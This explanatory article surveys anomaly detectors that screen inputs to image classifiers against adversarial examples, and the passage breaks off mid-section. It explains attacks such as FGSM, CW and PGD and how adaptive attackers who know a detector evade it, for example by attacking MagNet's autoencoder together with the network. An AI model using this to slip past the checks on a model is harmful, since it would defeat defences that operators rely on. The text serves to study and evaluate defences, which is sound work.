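# Anomaly detectors as input checks for deep neural networks: how they work and what they miss

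## How a screened network decides and how detectors are scored

In deep learning, an anomaly detector is a procedure that examines each input to a neural network and either accepts it or rejects it as suspect. It runs before or alongside the network and usually leaves the network unchanged. Detectors are added because a network trained to sort pictures into ten classes will assign every picture to one of the ten, often with high confidence, even if the picture shows something else or an attacker has altered it.

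### The network and the attack

A deep neural network is a chain of computations called layers. An image enters as a list of pixel values. Each layer multiplies its list by a matrix of weights, adds some constants, applies a simple function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations. The last layer produces one number per class, and a function called softmax turns those numbers into probabilities that sum to 1. The class with the highest probability becomes the label. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the network labels most of them correctly.

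Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network labels correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used two networks. One reached 99.4% on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. The other reached 91.5% on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images of ten kinds of object. Much of the research on detectors uses these two collections.

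A network with high clean accuracy can still be fooled by tiny changes to its input. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known example. An image classifier called GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added a faint, carefully computed pattern that changed each number in the image by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The photograph looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Because the confidence rose, a rule that rejects only low-confidence answers would have let this one through.

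The altered panda is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. An evasion attack is an attempt to make a trained model err by altering its input at the time of use. Such attacks predate the panda example. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces them to work from 2004 on spam filters, where a few well-chosen changes to an email could defeat the filter and leave the message readable.

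Researchers quantify "slightly" by setting a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change they allow the attacker to make. They measure the change in one of three ways. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, the L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single number. The panda attack had an L∞ budget of 0.007. Budgets make experiments comparable, but a real attacker doesn't have to stay within them.

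Goodfellow and colleagues used simple arithmetic to explain why so small a change can matter. Take a single unit that computes a weighted sum of *n* inputs, with weights of average size *m*. If the attacker changes every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by ε × *m* × *n*. No single input changes by more than ε, however large *n* is. Random noise of the same size moves the sum much less because its effects mostly cancel. If the weights are all of similar size, the typical change is only about ε × *m* × √*n*. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, *n* is about 150,000, so the attacker's change moves the sum nearly 400 times as far as random noise does. A real network is not a single weighted sum, but the researchers argued that networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

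Clean accuracy does not measure the effect of adversarial changes, so researchers also use robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. They cannot try every change, so they run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may find errors that these attacks missed.

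### From input to verdict

The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user who sends a selfie to a food-recognition service. Without a detector, the service has to label the face as pizza, salad or whatever other food is nearest. With a detector, the service handles the selfie as follows.

1. The input arrives, and the detector computes an anomaly score for it, a single number that is higher the stranger the input looks.
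2. The system compares the score with a threshold, a cut-off chosen in advance.
3. If the score is below the threshold, the network's label goes out as usual.
4. If the score is above it, the system withholds the label and turns to a fallback.

What the system does after rejecting an input depends on the application. A photo service can ask for another picture. A hospital might send the scan to a radiologist. Yang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that warns the driver and hands over control. A car without a driver would need a safe mode, such as slowing to a stop. How useful a rejection is depends on this fallback, which is easy to forget when reading papers that drop rejected images from the experiment.

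*A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the rule for its detector as follows. If the network assigns input *x* to class *i*, then *x* is an anomaly when *g*ᵢ(*x*) < τᵢ, where *g*ᵢ is the score and τᵢ the threshold for that class. Unlike scores that are high for anomalies, this one is high for normal inputs. Each threshold is set so that 95% of clean samples from its class pass. The score depends on activations from two layers of the network, so the network has to run before the detector can classify the input. Other detectors use only the input and can reject it before the network runs.

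### Foreign, corrupted and attacked inputs

"Anomaly" covers at least three different things, and a detector that is good at one may be poor at another.

Foreign inputs belong to none of the classes that the network learned. Examples are the selfie and a picture of a shirt shown to a network that reads digits, which Zhao and colleagues tested. Such inputs are usually called out-of-distribution, meaning that their kind is absent from the training data, whether or not anyone intended harm. Every label the network could give them is wrong, so rejecting them is the right response.

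Noisy or corrupted inputs belong to a known class, but something such as blur, bad light or a failing sensor has degraded them. A standard test set for these is ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of the large photo collection ImageNet. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses it to separate this kind of change from the arrival of new classes. It is less clear whether a detector should reject such inputs. In the benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), the ideal system still classifies known objects whose appearance has shifted and flags only unknown ones, so rejecting a blurred photo of a dog counts as a mistake. A hospital might well prefer to reject a blurred image. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that, depending on the change, the right response may be to clean up the input, discard it or retrain the network, and that a yes-or-no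 verdict cannot distinguish these cases.

Yang and colleagues group deliberately attacked inputs, such as the panda, with corrupted inputs because the true class has not changed. This grouping is statistically fair but hides a difference that matters for security. Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) point out in *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* that a foreign input has nothing to do with the particular network that receives it, whereas an attacker builds an adversarial example against a model. Unlike a natural source of corruption such as fog, an attacker can also look for the network's weak points and try again when a detector catches an attempt.

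The line between these categories is not perfectly clear. Zhao and colleagues include among their noise samples "fooling images", meaningless patterns evolved step by step until a network gives them a confident label. These are made deliberately, but they are not altered versions of other images. The distinction still matters in practice, because in the same experiments methods built for foreign inputs generally did badly on attacked ones, and vice versa. A good result on foreign inputs is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch attacked ones, and there is no way to tell beforehand which kind a system in service will receive.

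### How much the attacker knows

How well a detector catches attacks depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about it. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of this knowledge, and later reviews have largely kept them.

| Level | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Zero knowledge | The network, but not that a detector exists | Aim at the network alone |
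| Limited knowledge | The type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters | Build a similar detector, defeat that one, and hope the result carries over |
| Perfect knowledge | The detector's parameters as well | Search for an input that fools the network and passes the detector together |

The hope in the middle row is for transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model or detector to fool another trained separately. Transfer is common enough that keeping the parameters secret gives less protection than one might expect.

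An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, so the term fits both of the lower rows. The terms "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" mean full, partial and minimal knowledge. The US standards body NIST (2025) treats adaptive attacks as part of the white-box case. These three terms can mislead when a detector is present, because an attacker may know every weight in the network but nothing about the detector. It helps to check whether a paper means knowledge of the network or of the detector.

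A defender has to choose how much knowledge to assume an attacker has. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, accept that an attacker may know the classifier completely but find it less plausible that the same attacker also knows the detector completely. Biggio and Roli value the perfect-knowledge test because it bounds the damage that a less informed attacker could do. Full knowledge may be rare, but a defender can seldom show that it is absent, and an evaluation against attackers who are unaware of the detector doesn't measure how well it works against those who find out. Carlini and Wagner consider this the easiest test, one that any defence should pass trivially, and they evaded all ten of the detectors they studied once they took the detector into account.

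### Rates, thresholds and AUROC

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacked inputs that it rejects. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it rejects. Neither means much alone, since a detector that rejects everything has a TPR of 100%. Carlini and Wagner tested two detectors of a similar design on CIFAR-10 and found that catching 70% of attacks meant rejecting 40% of clean images, even though the attacks took no account of the detector.

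The designer can choose the FPR using only clean inputs. For an FPR of 5%, the designer scores a sample of clean inputs and sets the threshold at the score that only the most anomalous 5% exceed. This method has the advantage of requiring no examples of attacks, but it assumes that future clean inputs will resemble the sample, and a new camera may be enough to break this assumption. The TPR, by contrast, depends on the attacks chosen for the test, so a different attacker can change it even if the detector stays the same.

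To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot TPR against FPR for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve. This area, called AUROC, equals the chance that a random attacked input scores as more anomalous than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

AUROC can make a detector look better than it would be in use, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. For example, if the scores of clean and attacked inputs form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for an AUROC of 95%, the detector catches about 75% of attacks at an FPR of 5% and half at 1%. At 0.1%, which a busy service might need, it catches about 22%.

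The terms can also mislead, because papers define them differently. Yang and colleagues count normal inputs as "positive", as does much work on foreign inputs. Under that convention, the popular measure "FPR at 95% TPR" is the share of anomalies the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal inputs. A value of 20% is, in the terms defined above, a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 5%. Usage also varies in security research. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found several incompatible published formulas for "false alarm rate", some of which count missed attacks instead of false alarms.

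TPR and robust accuracy are not comparable because TPR measures how often a detector rejects attacked inputs, such as an altered picture of a panda, while robust accuracy measures how often a network still classifies them correctly. Robust accuracy with detection puts detectors and hardened networks on one scale. It is the share of inputs that the system classifies correctly when clean and either classifies correctly or rejects under every allowed change. A system that rejects everything scores zero because it also rejects the clean inputs.

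### When attacks are rare

Even when measured fairly, TPR and FPR don't account for how often attacks occur. If 100 of 1,000,000 inputs are attacks, a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% catches 95 of them. It also rejects 5% of the 999,900 harmless inputs, or 49,995. Only 95 of its 50,090 alarms are real, about 0.2%.

In general, if *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real:

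*p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so raising the TPR hardly helps. For half the alarms in the example to be real, the FPR would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500, roughly 500 times lower than the 5% at which researchers often set their thresholds. Such a low rate is also hard to measure, because a clean test set of 10,000 images would produce only about one false alarm.

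Network intrusion detection has the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small installation that logs a million records a day, about twenty of them left by intruders. A detector that caught every intrusion would still need an FPR of around 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At the same FPR, cutting the TPR to 70% would lower that share only to 58%. Axelsson expected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms. Two decades later, Erbacher calculated that a detector that wrongly flagged 0.37% of the data packets entering one large network would raise about 442,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst reviewed twelve alarms an hour, handling them would take roughly 37,000 analysts on every shift.

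Packets are an extreme case. For image classifiers, how much false alarms matter depends on the fallback. At the same rate of twelve an hour, human review of the 50,090 alarms above would take over 4,000 hours. If the fallback is a request to take the photo again, it would irritate one user in twenty, which some services could accept. The value of *p* can also change. If 100,000 of the million inputs were hostile during a concerted attack, 68% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

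### Four views of what to build

Researchers disagree about where to put the effort in defending a network. Some would screen the inputs, because a detector can protect a network already in use and attacks should leave some measurable trace. Others would harden the network so that it needs to reject fewer inputs, mainly through adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Sceptics doubt that detection is any easier than robust classification, and suspect that a detector that seems to work has not yet been tested against an attack that beats it. A fourth group would use detectors as one of several layers of defence, expecting each layer to stop only some attacks.

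## The case for screening: detectors that examine the input alone

Suppose a hospital's trained network reads scans well, but small changes to a scan can fool it. To harden the network, engineers would have to retrain it, test it again and perhaps accept lower accuracy on unaltered scans. They can avoid all of this by putting a detector in front of the network instead.

### Why keep the detector separate

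In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) argued at length for screening inputs. Their defence, also called MagNet, does not change the network's weights and uses at most its final output, so one design can protect many networks. They train it only on normal images. Adversarial training needs attacked images, and Meng and Chen object that nobody knows which attacks to train on or how much weight to give them.

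Detectors that learn from attacked images have the same problem. Meng and Chen cite one by Metzen and colleagues that rejected many normal images when trained on slightly altered ones, and missed slight alterations when trained on heavily altered ones. A detector trained only on clean images avoids this trade-off because it learns what normal inputs look like and flags any large enough departure, whatever method the attacker used.

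Advocates also hope the detector's faults will differ from the network's. An attacker who knows only the network computes a change from that network's weights, and there is no particular reason to expect the same change to fool a detector built for a different task. But attacks can transfer from one model to another. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) give transfer as a reason to doubt defences in which several classifiers trained on the same data vote on the label (*Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*). A detector that models the images themselves differs more from the classifier it protects than another classifier would, so attacks may be less likely to transfer to it.

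Wang and colleagues also offer evidence for checking the image rather than the network's later activations. They altered CIFAR-10 pictures of cats until a network labelled them "dog", then plotted the activations at several depths. At the input and the first layer, the altered cats were still separate from the real dogs. By the eleventh convolutional layer they lay between the cats and the dogs, and just before the output some were very close to real dogs. This is expected because the attack succeeds by making the network's final layers treat a cat as a dog. But raw images contain thousands of numbers with complicated relations between them, so "normal" is much harder to model at the input than near the output.

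Detectors that examine the input alone rely on attacked inputs differing measurably from ordinary ones. Nearly all possible patterns on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels look like static, and handwritten digits fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Researchers often picture this part as a manifold, a thin curved surface within that space. An attacker changes pixels to change the network's answer, without trying to keep the image on the surface, so the altered image probably ends up off it. Meng and Chen present this as something researchers suspect, and they don't claim to have proved it.

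Even if the premise is true, the attacker has kept the change small, so the altered input is still close to the surface. A detector therefore needs a measure on which a small change looks large. The methods below differ mainly in where that measure comes from.

### Directions in which clean images barely vary

In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of choosing new axes for a data set. The first axis points in the direction in which the images differ most. Each later axis is at right angles to the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. In photographs, the first axes tend to capture broad areas of light and dark. The last ones capture fine differences between neighbouring pixels, which clean images hardly show.

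To build the detector, the researchers centre the training images on zero and compute their covariance matrix *C*, which they factor as *C* = *U*Σ*U*ᵀ. The columns of *U* are the new axes, and Σ lists the variance λᵢ of clean images along each. A new image *x* becomes

Σ^(−1/2) *U*ᵀ*x*

so that each coordinate is divided by the spread that clean images have along that axis. The anomaly score is the variance of the coordinates at the tail of the list. For MNIST the tail starts at the 700th of 784 coordinates, for CIFAR-10 at the 2,500th of 3,072, and for Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, at the 10,000th of 12,288.

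*Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (2022) explains why the tail is the place to look. If the attacker's change is independent of the image and shifts its position along axis *i* by Δ*p*ᵢ, then the variance of attacked images along that axis is at most

λᵢ + E[Δ*p*ᵢ²]

where E means the average. Suppose the shift is 0.03. On an axis where clean images have a variance of 4, the variance rises to 4.0009 at most, and nobody would notice. On an axis where it is 0.0001, it can rise to 0.001, which is ten times the normal value.

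Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the detector against two attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the altered panda, takes one large step in the direction that most increases the network's error. The iterative version takes many small steps. The detector's AUROC against FGSM was 100% on all three collections. Its AUROC against the iterative attack was 100% on MNIST, 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 92.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. If the scores form two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 92.8% means the detector catches about two-thirds of attacks at an FPR of 5%.

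Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector, which was unusual at the time. They reran the iterative attack, this time requiring the image's score to stay within one standard deviation of the average for clean images. The attack never succeeded on MNIST, and it failed for 92% of the images on CIFAR-10. They still warned that future attacks might bypass the detector completely.

In their MNIST results, every FGSM image scored more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average, a suspiciously large distance. Clean digits probably vary so little along those axes that nearly any change would stand out. Carlini and Wagner later traced the MNIST signal to the blank borders around the digits and found the method ineffective on CIFAR-10.

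### Images that an autoencoder copies badly

MagNet replaces the straight axes of PCA with a model that can follow a curved surface. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. It first encodes the image in an internal form and then decodes it, and the designer restricts the internal form or adds noise in training so that the network can't simply pass every pixel through. In the notation of *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018), training minimises the average of

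‖*x* − *AE*(*x*)‖²

over clean images, where *AE*(*x*) is the copy. The score of a new image is its reconstruction error, ‖*x* − *AE*(*x*)‖. An autoencoder trained on digits should copy digits well and other things badly, so the error serves as a rough distance from the surface of normal images. Meng and Chen set the threshold from clean images, choosing it so that each detector on MNIST rejected at most 0.1% of them.

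Images very close to the surface have small reconstruction errors, so MagNet has two more parts. The first is another kind of detector, which runs the network on both the image and its copy and measures how much the class probabilities differ. A clean image and its copy should get nearly the same probabilities, but copying an attacked image may remove enough of the attacker's pattern to change them. The second part is the "reformer". If no detector flags the image, the system classifies the autoencoder's copy instead of the original.

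Meng and Chen count an attacked image as handled if the system either rejects it or labels it correctly. Their attackers knew the network but not MagNet's parameters. Without MagNet, Carlini and Wagner's attack (the CW attack), which was designed to find very small changes, reduced the network's accuracy to 0% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. With MagNet, the system handled 92.0% to 99.8% of these images on MNIST and 77.5% to 93.7% on CIFAR-10, depending on the version of the attack. The worst result across all the attacks tested was 76.3%, for an iterative attack on CIFAR-10. MagNet lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

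These results are for the whole system, and the reformer contributes much of the performance. Meng and Chen varied the CW attack's confidence setting, which controls how far the wrong label's score must exceed the others. The detectors catch the larger image changes that high settings require but miss the smaller ones at low settings, which the reformer often repairs. Both work less well at intermediate settings, though the system still handled over 80% of the images on CIFAR-10.

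In the review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) later tested MagNet's reconstruction detectors without the reformer or the probability comparison, again with attackers who took no account of them. Averaged over many attacks, the detectors caught 78.7% of attacked images on MNIST, 10.1% on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, where they also rejected 0.9% of clean images. Detection depended heavily on the size of the change. On CIFAR-10, the detectors caught every FGSM image with a budget of 32/255 but only 3% of those with a budget of 16/255. An autoencoder leaves some reconstruction error on any detailed photograph, and that error hides a faint pattern.

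The MagNet paper acknowledges that an attacker who knows the system's parameters can treat the network and the autoencoder as one larger network and attack that. In the paper's own test, this attack cut accuracy to roughly zero. As a defense, the paper proposes training eight different autoencoders and picking one at random for each input, much as a cipher relies on a secret key. It tests this on CIFAR-10 with the reformer alone, because the CW attack as published could not handle the detectors as well. An image built to defeat one autoencoder still got the right label over 90% of the time when the system used another, and accuracy with random choice was about 81%.

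That is almost exactly what we would expect if the attacker guessed the wrong autoencoder seven times in eight, since 7/8 of 92.5% is 81%. The protection therefore depends on the attacker preparing for only one of them. Meng and Chen assumed that defeating all the autoencoders at once would be infeasible. Aldahdooh and colleagues list MagNet among the defences that others have since circumvented. Meng and Chen had acknowledged that their good results might only mean that the attacks of the time were too weak.

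### Images that are improbable for their label

Another approach is to estimate how probable an image is. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe PixelDefend, a detector that uses a generative model, meaning a model of how the training images are distributed. The detector computes the model's probability for a new image, ranks it among those of the training images, and rejects the image if the rank is low enough. Likelihood has known failures as a measure of normality, and this comparison also ignores a useful clue, the label the network gave the image. If a faint pattern over a picture of a cat makes the network label it "dog", the picture may still be fairly probable as an image, even though it is very improbable as an image of a dog.

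Wang and colleagues built their detector around this clue. It takes the image and the label the network gave it, and uses no internal activations. It is based on a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator *G* turns a list of random numbers *z* into an image, and the discriminator *D* estimates the chance that an image *x* came from the real training data. They chose a version called AC-GAN, in which the generator also takes a class as input and the discriminator also gives a probability *p*(*c*|*x*) for each class *c*.

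If the network gives image *x* the label *ĉ*, the detector can compute three quantities:

- *D*(*x*), the chance that the image is real
- *p*(*ĉ*|*x*), the discriminator's probability for the network's label
- min over *z* of ‖*x* − *G*(*z*|*ĉ*)‖², the error of the closest image of class *ĉ* that the generator can make

Suppose an attacker alters a handwritten 6 so that the network reads 7. The discriminator, which learned separately, should give "7" a low probability. The generator can produce only 7s when asked for that class, so its closest match should still be a poor one. The best version of the detector on CIFAR-10 drops the generator and uses only

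log *D*(*x*) + log *p*(*ĉ*|*x*)

rejecting the image when this sum is too low.

The researchers tested FGSM and the CW attack, with attackers who knew the network but not the detector. They report the area under the curve only up to an FPR of 20%, because nobody would use a detector with more false alarms than that. Dividing this area by its maximum, 0.2, gives the average TPR over that range, which would be 10% for guessing. On CIFAR-10, the average TPR was 91% for FGSM and 94% to 95% for CW, depending on the attack's confidence. On Tiny-ImageNet it was between 75% and 79%, higher than for the four other detectors they ran there.

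Most of the benefit seems to come from using the label. An earlier GAN detector without it averaged only about 28% on CIFAR-10, although the two detectors also differ in other ways. The generator was nearly useless on CIFAR-10, with scores of 0.018 to 0.025, about the same as guessing. It could not reproduce clean photographs well, so a large error was weak evidence of an anomaly. It was also slow, taking 12.9 seconds per image compared with 0.002 seconds for the discriminator.

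Wang and colleagues limited the clean images to those the network had labelled correctly, which makes the results look better. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the network's accuracy was 61%, this excluded nearly four in ten images. A detector that looks for a mismatch between image and label would probably reject many of these, since the network's labels for them are wrong. A user might welcome those rejections, but the detector would reject clean images far more often than the reported FPR implies.

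The discriminator can also provide a fallback prediction. When the detector correctly rejected an attacked CIFAR-10 image, the discriminator's most probable class other than *ĉ* was the true one about 84% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also attacked the network and the detector together, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a detector threshold with a false positive rate of 14%. With no limit on the size of the change, the attack fooled both on every image. It needed larger changes and more steps than an attack on the network alone, which they claim as the detector's benefit.

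### A4D from start to finish

Each detector described so far learns what is normal from tens of thousands of images. A newer approach reuses a model already trained on far more. One such model is CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI trained on captioned images. CLIP turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and gives similar embeddings to an image and a text that match. The closeness of two embeddings *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity, *a*·*b* / (‖*a*‖‖*b*‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

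People mostly use CLIP to recognise what a picture shows. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (June 2026), Krakover, Levi and colleagues report that CLIP's embeddings also shift when an attacker alters a picture too slightly for a person to see. Their detector, A4D, checks whether the shift is towards descriptions of damage.

1. The designer writes ten text prompts, among them "An image with noise", "An image with unnatural texture" and "An image with adversarial perturbations". CLIP turns each into an embedding.
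2. The designer takes 200 clean images of the kind that the network will receive and computes the similarity of each to each prompt. This gives a table of 200 rows and 10 columns.
3. The designer rescales each column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and keeps the scaling for later.
4. PCA on the rescaled table gives the first principal component, a list of ten weights *v*₁ that marks the direction in which the 200 images differ most.
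5. When a new image arrives, CLIP computes its ten similarities, and the detector rescales them with the stored values to get a list *ũ*. The anomaly score is *ũ*ᵀ*v*₁, the weighted sum.
6. The system compares the score with a threshold and rejects the image if the score is higher.

If all ten weights were equal, each would be 1/√10. An attack that raised every similarity by two standard deviations would then raise the score by 2 × √10, or about 6.3.

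Krakover and colleagues report AUROC but don't set a threshold, so a user would have to choose one using clean images. The 200 clean images that the method already needs would be enough for an FPR of 5%, where ten of them would lie above the threshold, but too few for an FPR of 0.1%, where the expected number is 0.2.

Using the *first* component is curious, since Hendrycks and Gimpel looked for attacks in the directions where clean images vary least. A direction that combines the ten prompts may work because they all describe damage of some kind. The choice seems to matter little, since in a comparison on one network, PCA averaged 92.5% and the mean of the ten similarities, suitably scaled, averaged 91.0%. The detector's performance apparently depends mostly on CLIP and the wording of the prompts.

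The researchers attacked four image classifiers trained on Tiny-ImageNet, with a budget of 8/255 for the attacks that take one. PGD and BIM are iterative variants of FGSM, and AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks. CW and DeepFool look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Square works by trial and error, without access to the network's weights. A4D's AUROC, in per cent, was as follows.

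| Network | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | BIM | Square | CW | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 93.6 | 78.0 | 77.6 |
| ResNet34 | 94.7 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 86.3 | 85.6 |
| DeiT-Small | 99.2 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 93.8 | 95.4 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 98.2 | 62.8 | 63.5 |

Detection is weakest in the last two columns. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, an AUROC of 78% means catching about 29% of attacks at an FPR of 5%, and an AUROC of 63% about 12%. Krakover and colleagues attribute this to the kind of changes the attacks make. Most attacks make changes that resemble random noise, to which CLIP is sensitive, while the changes made by CW and DeepFool tend to follow the edges of objects already in the picture.

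A4D's high scores on FGSM and PGD are also less impressive because these attacks can be detected without a vision-language model. A simple wavelet-based estimate of image noise reached 99.6% for FGSM and 97.4% for PGD on Wide-ResNet. A4D's advantage is on the harder attacks, CW and DeepFool, where the wavelet method scored about 50% on every network.

Krakover and colleagues call the method "zero-shot", meaning that it needs no attacked examples. None of the 200 images was attacked, but the researchers did use attacked examples in designing the method. They chose the prompts by hand according to how well they performed on validation data, and used attacked images to compare PCA with the alternatives. The method is also sensitive to the wording of the prompts. "An image with noise" is one of the ten, while "A noisy image" hardly separated clean images from attacked ones. The PCA figures for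 the validation set are identical to the main results for DeiT-Small, so the results for the other three networks are a better guide to how A4D would perform elsewhere.

The paper does not test A4D against an attacker who targets it, since every attack in the table aimed only at the classifier. CLIP's weights are public and the paper lists all ten prompts, so an attacker trying to keep the score low would lack little more than the 200 clean images and the threshold.

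### The response-profile detector

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) presents a detector that also compares images with text prompts, but its 70 prompts describe ordinary contents in seven categories: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. The idea is that an attack on a picture of a ship disturbs the whole pattern of how strongly the picture resembles other things, as well as its similarity to "ship".

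The detector condenses this pattern into 43 numbers. Four for each category describe the size and spread of its similarities. Others measure whether prompts with related meanings get similar values, and how much the pattern changes when the system shifts, blurs or adjusts the contrast of the picture slightly. Two of them measure the distance from clean images directly. For a category *k* with similarities *s*ₖ, the distance is

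(*s*ₖ − *s̄*ₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (*s*ₖ − *s̄*ₖ)

where *s̄*ₖ is the average for clean images and Σₖ is their covariance. As in the PCA detector, dividing by the normal spread makes a small shift count for more where clean images vary little. A small neural network then turns the 43 numbers into a score.

That small network is trained on attacked images as well as clean ones, so the detector lacks the advantage that Meng and Chen valued most. It is also less separate from the classifier it protects. A4D uses CLIP to protect a different classifier, whereas this detector uses the responses of the vision-language model that is itself the classifier under attack.

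| | A4D | Response-profile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10, describing damage | 70, describing contents |
| Data for fitting | 200 clean images | Clean and attacked images |
| What it protects | A separate image classifier | The vision-language model it reads |
| AUROC for CW on Tiny-ImageNet | 63% to 86% | 92% to 99.5% if trained on CW, 91.5% to 99% if trained on PGD |
| Attacker who targets the detector | Not tested | Mean AUROC of 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10 |
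| Time per image | 9 ms, in batches of 64 | About 30 ms, one at a time |

The AUROC figures for CW can't be compared directly, because the two groups attacked different models with different settings. Still, based on these figures, training on attacked images seems to help even against a new attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a detector on PGD alone and tested it on four other attacks, and its AUROC stayed above 90% on all three image datasets. Detection was sometimes considerably worse when the attack was unfamiliar. With one model on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for CW was 99.6% when the detector had trained on CW and 90.4% when it had trained on PGD.

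Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested attacks that take the detector into account, which Krakover and colleagues did not. They used CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another collection of small photographs. For PGD on CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from about 99% to 82.4%. The mean over three attacks was 79.3%, compared with 66% to 69% for four older detectors under the same procedure. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe this as retaining substantial discrimination, which is fair as a comparison with the older detectors. On the bell-curve assumption, however, 79.3% corresponds to catching about 31% of attacks at an FPR of 5%, so a hospital using the detector at that threshold would miss roughly two attacks in three.

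## Detectors that use the network's own responses

The response-profile detector uses the responses of the model it protects. Many designers do this with ordinary image classifiers too, checking the network's activations or output probabilities for signs that an input is abnormal.

### What activations add and what they cost

Pixel values are a poor guide to an image's class. If a photo of a dog shifts sideways by a few pixels, nearly every number in it changes, although the dog is the same. Training pushes a network's later layers to discard such differences and keep the ones that separate the classes. Pictures of dogs therefore end up with similar activations even when their pixels have little in common, so distance between activations reflects class better than distance between pixels does.

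Activations also help with Wang and colleagues' comparison between an image and the label the network gave it. To make the network label a cat "dog", an attacker has to move the last activations into the region that the output layer treats as "dog". This region is much larger than the cluster where real dogs fall, so an altered cat may be inside the region but outside the cluster. Most of the detectors below look for such inputs.

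These detectors rely on the same network that the attacker is trying to fool. Suppose an attacker alters an image of a cat until its activations at some layer equal those of a real dog image. The network computes everything after that layer from those activations alone, so any detector that reads only that layer or later ones must give both images the same score, whatever its formula or training data. A detector that reads pixels can still give them different scores, because the images themselves differ. Relying on the network also makes the attacker's search easier. Someone who has the network's weights can compute how each pixel affects each activation, and needs only the detector's own parameters to compute how each pixel affects the detector's score.

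How much independence a detector loses depends on which layers it uses. In Wang and colleagues' plots, altered images mix with real ones only near the output. To match another image's first-layer responses, an altered image would need nearly the same pixels as that image, which a small perturbation budget rules out. A detector that uses several layers therefore keeps some of the independence that a last-layer detector loses. But using several layers is not equivalent to using several independent detectors, because the network computes each layer from the one before.

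### Density in the last hidden layer

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measure how crowded the neighbourhood of an input is. Let φ(*x*) be the activations of the last hidden layer, and let *X*ₜ be the training images of the class *t* that the network assigned to *x*. The density score is

*K*(*x*) = Σ exp(−‖φ(*x*) − φ(*x*ᵢ)‖² / σ²)

with the sum running over the images *x*ᵢ in *X*ₜ. The bandwidth σ sets how far a neighbour's influence reaches. If σ is 1, a training image at distance 1 adds 0.37 to the sum and one at distance 3 adds about 0.0001, so only close neighbours count. A low sum suggests an anomaly.

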